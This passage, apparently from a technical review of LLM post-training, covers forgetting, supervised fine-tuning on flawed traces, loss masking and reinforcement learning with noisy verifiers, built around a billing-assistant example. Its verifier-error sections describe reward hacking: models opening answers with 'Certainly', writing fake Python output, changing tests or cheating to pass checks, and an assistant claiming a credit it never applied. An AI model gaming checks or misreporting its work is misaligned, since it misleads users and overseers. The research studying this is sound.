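| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 31.8% | 58.6% | 31.8% | 59.4% |

Replay also kept training stable at the learning rates where GRPO alone collapsed. These tests replayed solutions to the current task, so they don't show that replaying billing traces would protect roaming skills. The company would have to replay roaming traces for that. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses replay in a simple model of SFT with one old behaviour and one new one. If old examples make up a tenth of the training mix, the best-fitting policy uses the old behaviour a tenth of the time, and if there are no old examples,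 it never does.

Working directly on the weights can reduce forgetting and loss of variety without any stored traces. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of a late SFT checkpoint with those of an early one. The averaged model had better single-attempt accuracy than the late checkpoint and better pass@k than the early one, and it improved faster under later RL. Luo and colleagues recorded which weights moved most during each task and penalised further movement in them. This reduced the drop in performance per earlier task to about 3 points, compared with 18 for a similar RL method without the penalty. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left the drop at 16.

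That last result is a reason to be cautious about low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small added set. They limit how training can change the model, and a developer can remove one to get the old model back. But the model can still forget if the changes they allow are the harmful ones.

Developers can also use both methods at different stages of training. *OneReason Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2026) describes a model that recommends videos, products, advertisements and live streams on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. After RL on all four areas at once, the model did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it answered directly. After RL on one area alone, reasoning helped. The team therefore ran RL on each area separately, then combined the resulting models into one by rejection-sampling fine-tuning or on-policy distillation. The phone company could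 do the same with billing and roaming. The combined model would learn from traces written by specialised versions of itself, and Chen and colleagues' SFT on saved RL traces suggests that such text causes little forgetting.

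## Supervised training on traces that contain errors

SFT raises the probability of every token in its target, so if the phone company stores a trace in which the assistant adds the $10 credit, training makes adding the credit more likely. In this narrow sense, SFT does teach a model to repeat errors. The harm depends on what surrounds the error in the trace and on whether the loss includes it. The billing question gives four cases:

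| Stored trace | What SFT makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Adds the credit and reports $60 | Adding the credit |
| Charges the new plan's $40 for the whole month and reports $40 | The shortcut |
| Adds the credit, notices the mistake, subtracts the credit and reports $40 | Adding the credit, and then noticing |
| The same trace, with the wrong step left out of the loss | Noticing the mistake after making it |

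### Wrong traces as targets

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, planted errors in training data on a large scale. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of about 7,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions. To make the errors realistic, they first collected 601 wrong traces from a model partway through RL and sorted the mistakes by hand. Six types covered 94% of the traces:

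- a wrong result for a calculation
- a number that appears from nowhere
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place
- an unnecessary extra step
- a missing step

A program then inserted one error into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. Misra and colleagues put the error in either the first or the last equation. They made the steps wrong, the final answer wrong, or both, and they raised the share of corrupted traces from 10% to 100% in ten stages. With six error types, this produced 360 corrupted training sets, plus one clean set.

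After SFT on the clean set, the model solved 43.61% of the test problems within two attempts. Average accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted traces rose, and reached 13.80% when every trace contained an error. The original model had solved 21.99% in a single attempt, so training only on corrupted traces was worse than no training. An error in the first equation lowered accuracy more than one in the last. Traces with correct steps and a wrong final answer lowered it the most, and traces with wrong steps and the correct answer lowered it the least, partly because the test checks only the final answer.

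Misra and colleagues then ran GRPO on all 361 models, with rewards based on the correct answers, and accuracy returned to about 60% for every model. The clean start reached 60.71%, and no corrupted start finished more than 1.83 points lower, even though the weakest of the corrupted models had scored almost zero before RL. RL could start from such low accuracy because it ran for 40,000 steps with eight rollouts each. Even at one success in 5,000 attempts, that would yield about 64 successes to learn from. They also report that accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after RL. But the average after RL was within half a point of the clean start at every level of corruption, so there was little variation to predict.

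Their most surprising result came from traces that demonstrate only the answer format. Each is three lines long and contains a single sum, which in one version is wrong (for instance, 655 + 115 = 26). After SFT on eight of these wrong sums, GRPO reached 69.30%, compared with 60.71% after SFT on a full set of correct solutions and 35.00% without SFT. The errors themselves didn't help, since the best result after SFT on correct sums was 69.82%. Eight correct sums led to only 60.93%, which suggests that chance plays a large part with so few examples. The grading program accepts an answer only in the exact format, so a model that never learned the format loses marks for that alone.

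Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the form of an answer from SFT and the reasoning from RL. They suspect that long SFT on detailed solutions narrows what the model tries during RL. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the eight short sums and the thousands of worked solutions differ in both number and content. All the results come from one small model and one easy dataset, and the planted errors were all numerical. The RL training also used the right answer to every question. Chu and colleagues found that RL could not restore the performance of a model that SFT had overfit to one rule, but they tested the model under a different rule. RL might therefore undo the effects of bad billing traces, since a script can grade new attempts, but bad habits would remain on questions without a verifier.

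### When wrong traces help

Other experiments seem to show that a model can learn by imitating failed attempts. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on solutions written by people and on traces from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They separated the Gemma traces by whether the final answer was right. The Countdown task, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, has no human solutions.

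| Test | Model | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Competition mathematics | Gemma 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Competition mathematics | Gemma 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Short Python programs | Gemma 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Short Python programs | Llama 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
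| Short Python programs | Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | | 18% | 34% |

Wrong-answer traces beat human solutions in every row that has both. However, human solutions were a weak standard, since SFT on thousands of them brought no improvement over the 17% of competition problems that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already solved with four worked examples in its prompt. Wrong-answer traces did worse than right-answer traces from the same source in eight of ten rows, by a wide margin on Countdown, so a company that can obtain both kinds should still prefer the right ones.

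Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hint Tuning* that removing traces with wrong answers made their training worse. Their method teaches a reasoning model to write less by training it on 1,000 of its own traces, shortened. A model trained on the full set scored 50.0% and 53.3% on the mathematics competitions AIME25 and HMMT25. With only the 421 traces that had right answers, the scores were 43.3% and 33.3%.

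This is weak evidence that wrong traces help. The filtered set was less than half the size of the full set, so a fair test would have compared it with 421 traces chosen at random. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two and six problems. After training on either set, the model scored far below its original 73.3% on AIME25. In the main results of *Hint Tuning*, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same full method scores only 32.7% on HMMT25, slightly below the filtered set's 33.3%.

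#### Sound steps, familiar wording and hard problems

Wrong traces likely help in part because most of their steps are sound. In the $60 billing trace, the account lookup and the charges for both plans are correct before the error occurs, and SFT reinforces those steps too. To test the limits of this, Chandra and colleagues had the large Gemma model write traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with right-answer traces and trained the 2-billion-parameter model on them. Its accuracy on competition problems was 23% with no flawed traces, and fell to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% when flawed traces made up 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. Training only on flawed traces therefore left the model less accurate than the untrained model, which scored 12% without worked examples.

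There is similar evidence from software repair. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on traces from a much larger coding agent. The share of issues that the trained model resolved rose from 41.0% to 42.2% when the training set also included about 4,000 traces in which the agent had failed to fix the bug but had passed a check that it found the right file. That is only about six more issues on a 500-issue benchmark, and the larger training set may explain some of the gain.

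Another possible reason is that model-written text is easier for a model to learn from, as Karan and colleagues found when they rewrote expert solutions. When Chandra and colleagues had the large Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions, accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion one. The Gemma model was told to keep the content unchanged, so this comparison separates the effect of wording from that of correctness. But the completely flawed traces produced the worst model even though their wording was about as familiar to the small model as that of the correct traces, with a starting loss of 0.59 against 0.57, compared with 0.86 for the human solutions.

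Discarding wrong answers also tends to remove the hardest problems from the data. In *Hint Tuning*, the filter mostly removed long traces on difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length dropped from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. In Chandra and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the wrong traces came from 594 problems that the large model sometimes failed, while the other two sets covered 594 problems drawn at random. Harder problems could therefore explain why training on the wrong traces gave slightly better results. But hard problems don't always help. Hou and colleagues got better results when they dropped problems that were never solved during RL, even though another of their successful training sets consisted mostly of wrong rollouts.

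For the phone company, sound steps are the most practical of the three. If it has only the failed $60 trace, it could train only on the text before the credit. That would keep the useful part without teaching the mistake, but the company would need to know where the mistake is.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Filtering traces by their final answers lets through some with faulty reasoning. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a counting problem in which a student must choose four courses, including English and at least one mathematics course. The trace counted the same three programs of study three times and added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9, which happened to be the right answer. The researchers inspected ten right-answer traces from each of two models and judged four from Gemma and two from Qwen to be fundamentally flawed.

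*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often stronger models' solutions contain false steps despite having the right answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists checked most of the solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained at least one false step.

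Most of those errors did not matter to the answer:

| Where the error was | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an attempt that the model abandoned or repaired | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a calculation that did not affect the requested answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 |

In one of the last two, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model argued from the amplitude instead of the frequency but still gave the right answer, "down". By this count, only about 1% of the right answers rested on a bad argument. The 16% figure is less certain, because the physicists' judgments of whether a solution contained an error differed from the AI debate's about one time in five.

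The overall rate is close to the one Uesato and colleagues reported in 2022 for grade-school problems, where human raters found a bad step in 11% to 20% of solutions with right answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the physics questions are far harder and the labelling rules differ. The rate depends more on the type of question than on the year. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on a standard mathematics test. But when models had to pick the better of two responses, they often chose correctly and gave flawed reasons, because a choice between two options is easy to guess. A refund decision would be easy to guess for the same reason.

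Models can also reach an answer without working it out. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that jump to the correct result after confused or disconnected reasoning. They asked the model to answer the same problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This suggests the model often remembered the answer from earlier training.

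They also built a set of 32 problems on which every right answer from their own small model came with an unsound solution. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers had unsound solutions, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The problems were chosen because they are prone to this fault, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary traces.

Few experiments measure how SFT on traces with flawed steps but right answers affects later reasoning. Misra and colleagues' sets with wrong steps and right answers did the least damage, but their program had inserted the right answer after steps that led to a different one. The steps in a natural shortcut do lead to its answer, so a model could learn the shortcut as a method. The $40 shortcut would then fail on the next customer's bill, where the new plan's price differs from the correct total. Asking the question again with different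 prices would reveal the shortcut.

A developer can also filter on how the model succeeded. Tao and colleagues removed about 500 low-quality successes from 14,600, including ones in which the agent had passed by changing the tests. The share of issues resolved rose from 40.4% to 41.0%, a difference of about three issues. This is too small to establish much, but removing the data did no visible harm. The result covers only one round of training, and failures accepted into the training data can do more damage over repeated rounds.

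### Mistakes followed by corrections

If a tenth of the stored billing traces contain the mistake of adding the credit, followed by a correction, a model that learned this mixture exactly would make the same mistake in a tenth of its own traces and correct it each time. The final answers would be right, but those traces would be somewhat longer. Whether real models behave this way depends on how well they learn the correction.

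In an early experiment, described in *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on artificial grade-school math problems in which mistakes appeared, each immediately followed by a correction. This "retry" data raised accuracy, and the models rarely made mistakes even when the error rate in the data was high. The researchers concluded that a model needs retry data during pretraining to truly learn to correct itself. A company that adds a few corrected traces to a finished model is doing something much more limited.

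*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) then examined teaching correction by SFT on a finished model and found two ways it could fail. The model could learn to repeat its first answer unchanged, which is a safe choice if many first answers are already right. Or it could learn to fix the mistakes in the training data but not its own, which are different. The paper's alternative, SCoRe, uses RL on two attempts in a row. It trains in two stages and adjusts the reward to encourage the model to improve its first answer rather than repeat it.

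SCoRe has had mixed results in newer tests. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline with two recent models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With 24 tries at each problem, SCoRe solved 78.7% of the problems with one model and 82.7% with the other, compared with 77.4% and 78.2% for independent sampling. On new problems, its average score was 1.3 points higher than the untrained model's in one case and 0.6 points lower in the other.

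The same experiments included a form of SFT that removes the mistakes. The model saw its previous attempt and the verdict on it, and tried again. When it succeeded, it rewrote the answer without mentioning the earlier attempt. SFT on the rewrites that were still correct improved scores in programming and science. In mathematics, it lowered them from 84.1% to 76.9% for one model and from 89.1% to 81.3% for the other.

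On-policy distillation from the same attempts raised the mathematics scores to 91.9% and 90.6%. The teacher was a copy of the model that could also see the earlier attempt and its verdict. Both methods drew on the same successes. They probably differed because the model wrote the rewritten solutions while it could see extra information, so the solutions didn't resemble what it would write without that information. Perfect traces made from user corrections could have the same problem.

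#### Why recovery is difficult

An error in a model's context influences what the model writes next. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a failed attempt at a problem and told them to check it before writing a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On a small set of competition problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 19%, while GPT-5 dropped from 88% to 82%. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect.

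Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions in a number game and found that attempts made after a failed one resembled it more closely than attempts made without one. They also used SFT to teach models to start from scratch after judging an attempt to be wrong. This raised accuracy, but not to the level models reached without the failed attempt.

Another approach is to begin the model's reasoning with one wrong step and train it to continue from there. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using GRPO and rewarding only the final answer. The flawed step was part of the prompt, so the model practised recovering from an error without having to produce one.

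On 100 test problems that began with a wrong step, the model trained on flawed starts solved 24%, compared with 19% after GRPO on ordinary problems and 20% with no training. Both trained models solved 41% of the ordinary test problems. The five-point difference could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about four points. The training also used RL, so the result doesn't show that SFT on flawed starts would do the same.

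For SFT, a developer may be able to leave out many of the repeated checks and much of the backtracking in long reasoning traces. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut out the middle of each trace, where models often do both. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 shortened traces averaged 75.2% over three tests, compared with 73.5% when trained on complete traces. Two smaller models gained 1 to 2 points. Training on only the end of each trace gave worse results than training on the complete trace. The cut removes sound steps along with mistakes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of errors.

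### Leaving the mistake out of the loss

A developer can keep a corrected mistake in the trace without training the model to make it. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\,\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The multiplier $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in the mistake and 1 for all others. In the billing trace, the words that add the credit get 0, so training does not make them more likely. They still appear in $y_{<t}$ when the model predicts "that should be subtracted". Training therefore raises the probability of the correction, given the mistake. This is called loss masking.

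Developers differ in how much they mask. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* has the model answer, criticise its answer and revise it if necessary. It masks a wrong first answer and trains on the criticism and revision. *Agentic-R1* (2025), which trains a model to combine written reasoning with code, masks everything before the switch from wrong reasoning to right, as well as any code that failed to run. This is simpler than finding individual mistakes, but it also excludes correct steps in the masked part from training. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) masks only the thoughts and actions in the wrong steps.

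Tao and colleagues measured the benefit for software agents. Their program searched each training trace for error messages from the computer and masked the action that caused each one, such as a command with an invalid setting. It made an exception for errors that appeared while the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests, because a failing test is often the information the agent needs.

| Share of issues resolved | Without masking | With masking |
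|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.4% | 52.6% |

The gain is 10 or 11 issues out of 500 at each size. It was slightly larger, at 2.4 and 3.0 points, when training mixed easy and hard tasks instead of starting with the easy ones. All four comparisons show a gain, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although they share the same data and benchmark. The result suggests that training on the unmasked mistakes lowered performance. About a fifth of the training traces had failed to fix the bug, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from mistakes in the successful ones.

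Error messages made this masking easy. The assistant that adds a credit instead of subtracting it gets no error message, so masking that mistake requires checking the individual step. For bills, the company's script could do this by comparing each amount in the trace with its own. The script would calculate $30 for the old plan, $20 for the new plan, and then $40 after the credit, where the assistant wrote $60.

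## Reinforcement learning when the verdict is wrong

The billing script can check individual steps because it has the plan prices. Most verdicts are less reliable. A customer might thank the assistant for an incorrect $60 bill (a false positive), or a script might reject a correct bill because the assistant wrote "forty dollars" (a false negative). GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so one wrong verdict changes the update for the whole group. If all four rollouts fail but the verifier accepts one, GRPO reinforces that failure, whereas with correct verdicts the group would not have changed the model.

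If the verifier's errors are random, the false updates they cause tend to cancel out over many groups of rollouts. But if the verifier always accepts the most confident-sounding failure, the false updates add up and the model learns to sound confident.

### Random errors and the factor J

Let $f_+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of failed traces that the verifier accepts, and $f_-$ the false-negative rate, the share of successful traces that it rejects. Suppose the errors depend only on whether the trace succeeded. A successful trace then earns an average reward of $1-f_-$ and a failed one earns $f_+$. If $r^*$ is the correct verdict (1 or 0) and $r$ the one the verifier gives, then

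$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=f_+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-f_+-f_-$$

Every trace gets the same $f_+$, so subtracting a baseline removes it. This leaves the correct reward multiplied by $J$, which shrinks the policy gradient by the same factor.

With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, $J$ is 0.7. If the assistant gets a bill right in 25% of its attempts, the average reward is $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.2=0.375$. A successful trace then has an average advantage of $0.9-0.375=0.525$ instead of 0.75, and a failed one has $0.2-0.375=-0.175$ instead of −0.25. Both are 0.7 times their correct values.

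GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which verifier errors change too. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in RL, that the factor $J$ is exact only without this division. The division lowers the factor from 0.7 to about 0.63 in the example, and to 0.17 on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time. GRPO normally gives rare successes extra weight, but false positives make success look common, so most of the extra weight disappears.

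### What J predicts, and a test on code

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where training with such errors ends up. They group the traces a model might write for a prompt into right and wrong approaches, and follow the total probability $p$ of the wrong ones under GRPO. In the simplest case, with one approach of each kind, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

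where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything apart from $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out, and errors affect only how long that takes. At zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong traces equally often and training has no direction. Below zero, wrong answers take over. A KL penalty changes this prediction. Training then settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on $J$, so a longer run doesn't make up for a poor verifier.

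They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
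| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. But the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, while the noisy runs were still behind, so the results don't show that the noisy runs would have caught up.

The two rows at 0.3 have the same $J$, but false positives did more damage. The formula can account for this through $\sigma(p)$. At the starting success rate, 70% false negatives leave few rewards, so the standard deviation is small, whereas 70% false positives make it large. The predicted speed is therefore more than twice as high with false negatives, at least for large groups of rollouts.

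### How much random error RL tolerates

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can tolerate wrong verdicts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and reversed the verdict on every rollout for a random 40% of questions. That gives a $J$ of 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct verdicts. When they reversed half the verdicts, training failed, as a $J$ of zero predicts.

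Much of that improvement didn't depend on the verdicts. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded stock phrases such as "First, I need to", and accuracy still rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.21% before declining. Because a model can gain 65 points on this test without any check of its answers, the test is a weak measure of how well a model learns from noisy verdicts.

Other models tolerate fewer wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of verdicts were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at $J = 0.4$. Lv and colleagues attribute the model's poor tolerance to weak reasoning, since it also performed badly with correct verdicts.

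The effect of errors also depends on whether they reverse the verdicts for whole groups or for single rollouts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems. Reversing a whole group's verdicts reverses all its advantages, so if this happens with probability $q$, the average update is $1-2q$ times the correct one. At a 10% error rate, the best validation score was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with single rollouts reversed, compared with 0.900 for correct verdicts. This is probably because a group in which every rollout succeeded still gives no contrast when all its verdicts are reversed, whereas reversing just one verdict creates a false contrast. Lv and colleagues had assumed that single-rollout errors hardly matter. The comparison includes only two runs with single-rollout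 errors, and even for whole-group errors the confidence intervals are consistent with losses of several points.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a judging model. A judge with 30 billion parameters led to a score of 0.871, and one with 4 billion led to 0.704.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if nothing about the prompt or the trace affects it except whether the trace is correct, and systematic if it depends on their content, such as a format or a keyword. A model can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones.

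Gupta and Joshi trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using altered versions of a correct checker. One version also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and mostly went on to do the sum properly, but once nearly every rollout passed, the checker provided little signal for improving its arithmetic. Another version accepted any answer containing "python", and the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented output. They report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python", and 85.6% with the unaltered checker.

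The outcome depended on how often the model already used the trigger and whether traces containing it were better or worse than average. Common triggers led to collapse if they tended to appear in worse traces and to a plateau if they tended to appear in better ones. When rare triggers tended to appear in worse traces, correct verdicts eliminated them before the model could exploit them.

Measuring $J$ before training can't reveal this danger. If 5% of failed traces contain the trigger and the verifier makes no other mistakes, $J$ starts at 0.95 but falls to zero once every trace contains the trigger, because the verifier then accepts everything. A verifier with a lower initial error rate can do more harm. Accuracy plateaued when the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the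 start but the outcome was worse, probably because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned to do the sums. The OLMo model kept answering in English but added repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

Across their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error matters more than its frequency:

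| Kind of error | Example | Usual result of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Verdicts reversed by chance | Slower learning, and lower final accuracy in a short run or with a KL penalty |
| False positive that the model can trigger | A judge that accepts a stock opening | Plateau or collapse |
| False negative that the model can avoid | A checker that rejects one format | Delay |
| Error tied to the question | A wrong answer in the key | Gradual loss of accuracy |

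Models do not exploit every weak test. In one surveyed experiment, incomplete Python test suites raised the training reward by 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems. In another, a judging model accepted stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the evidence comes mostly from one family of models.

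### The dispute over wrong labels

A wrong answer key is a different problem from a verdict that flips by chance. If the key wrongly lists $60 for the phone bill, the verifier rejects every correct trace, so $f_-$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-f_+$. For that question, $J$ is negative if the model sometimes answers $60 and zero if it never does.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these active and inactive labels. An active label teaches the model a wrong answer, while an inactive one is never reached by any rollout, so the model learns nothing from the question. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 problems, some with unreachable labels. Training raised its average on six mathematics tests from 24.8% to 44.5% when 10% of the labels were unreachable, but only to 36.1% when half were.

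*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier experiment were right. In that experiment, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that a Qwen model trained entirely on these labels came within 5% of one trained on right answers, which suggested that wrong labels do little harm. Zhu and Kang found that 8 of a sample of 20 labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. A fuller check, using GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and manual inspection, removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems.

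When Zhu and Kang retrained the model on the remaining labels, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct labels, and no better than when they rewarded only the answer format. When they used random numbers as labels, training made the model worse. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. None of five modified RL methods, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards, closed the gap when half the labels were wrong.

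Their second experiment used real human mistakes. They checked 600 database questions and found errors in 372 of the reference answers. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

Gupta and Joshi explain the disagreement by the type of error. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang used labels that matched the model's own mistakes and stayed wrong every time. This explains most, but not all, of the disagreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and found test performance close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of labels wrong. Zhu and Kang saw measurable losses at 20% to 30% and found no safe level. The remaining dispute is over a few points of performance at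 moderate error rates, and over how much the result depends on the model and the subject.

### Which user mistakes a model can learn

Customers sometimes make mistakes that have nothing to do with the assistant's reply, such as pressing the wrong button or confusing this bill with last month's. If these mistakes are equally likely whatever the assistant writes, they lower $J$ and slow training.

Other mistakes depend on the question. When a customer changes plan, the company splits the month between the two plans, and customers who don't know this will object to correct bills. If they reject 80% of the correct bills and accept 30% of the wrong ones, $J$ for these questions is −0.1, and training on their verdicts would make the assistant worse at answering them.

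Mistaken verdicts are dangerous when they depend on how the reply sounds. Suppose customers approve 90% of correct replies, 10% of plainly worded wrong replies, and 90% of wrong replies that open with a confident assurance. If 5% of wrong replies open that way, the false-positive rate is 14% and $J$ is 0.76, which looks safe. If training makes every reply open that way, the false-positive rate rises to 90% and $J$ falls to zero.

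Judging by the arithmetic experiments, a confident tone would probably lead to a plateau, as "Certainly" did, because a model can sound confident and still do the work correctly. Claiming to have applied a credit without applying it replaces the work, as the imitation code did, and could lead to collapse. Customers who can't see the account records can't tell whether the credit was applied, as Kongsilp's test with simulated customers showed. Extending the arithmetic results to real users is an inference, because Egashira and colleagues wrote their triggers into a program.

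A customer's random mistake can also become a lasting error. If the customer misremembers the date of the plan change and says the total should be $35, and the company stores $35 as the answer, every later rollout is graded against that wrong answer. The company should compute the total itself and use the customer's figure only as a reason to check.

Occasional reliable verdicts help. When Egashira and colleagues switched to the correct checker for one training step in ten, progress that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required the correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger in most cases.

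### The same wrong verdicts in supervised fine-tuning

None of these experiments ran RL and SFT on the same wrong verdicts, so a comparison has to rest on arithmetic and indirect evidence. With the error rates from the first example and a 25% success rate, the verifier accepts 37.5% of all traces, and 60% of those are correct. A model that fitted them exactly would succeed 60% of the time. Further passes over the same traces can't raise that figure. Fresh sampling can, because each round multiplies the odds of success by

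$$\frac{1-f_-}{f_+}=\frac{0.9}{0.2}=4.5$$

so the success rate would go from 25% to 60%, 87% and 97%. The multiplier is above 1 exactly when $J$ is above zero. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore has the same threshold as RL.

When the verifier wrongly rejects a good trace, SFT discards it, while GRPO makes it less likely. When the verifier accepts a bad trace, SFT trains on it as if it were good. GRPO also reinforces it, but if the verifier's errors are random, similar traces that were correctly rejected counteract this. If the verifier favours confident replies, both methods make confident replies more common, though a single round of SFT limits how far this can go.

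Yang and colleagues point out that every wrong label affects training in ordinary supervised classification, whereas in RL a label matters only if the model can produce it. SFT on a written solution with a wrong answer trains the model on the error even if the model would never have produced that answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids this because none of the model's own traces would match the wrong answer key, so none would be kept for training.

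False positives in SFT data can also do harm during later RL. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, who fine-tuned six models on traces, 1.2% of which passed the test by cheating. Two of the models began cheating within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance collapsed. Misra and colleagues found that RL could repair a model after SFT on corrupted traces, but they used correct answers as the reward.

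### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A verifier that reads only the answer accepts the $40 shortcut every time. If the company wants sound working, that is a systematic false positive. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, propose verifiable process supervision, which rewards individual claims inside a trace. They begin with SFT on traces in a fixed layout, so that a program can find each claim. During RL, the program checks the claims against known facts and computes

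$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the score for claims of type $k$, the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much the steps count. The weights shift during training toward the types of claim the model still gets wrong.

The main test was chess. The model considers several moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and picks one. A chess engine supplies the facts. A second test used grade-school word problems, where a program can check each calculation.

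| Task and model | Training | Correct answers | Answers that agree with the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen 8B | SFT only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| | RL on answers | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| | RL on answers and steps | 53.6% | 97.8% |
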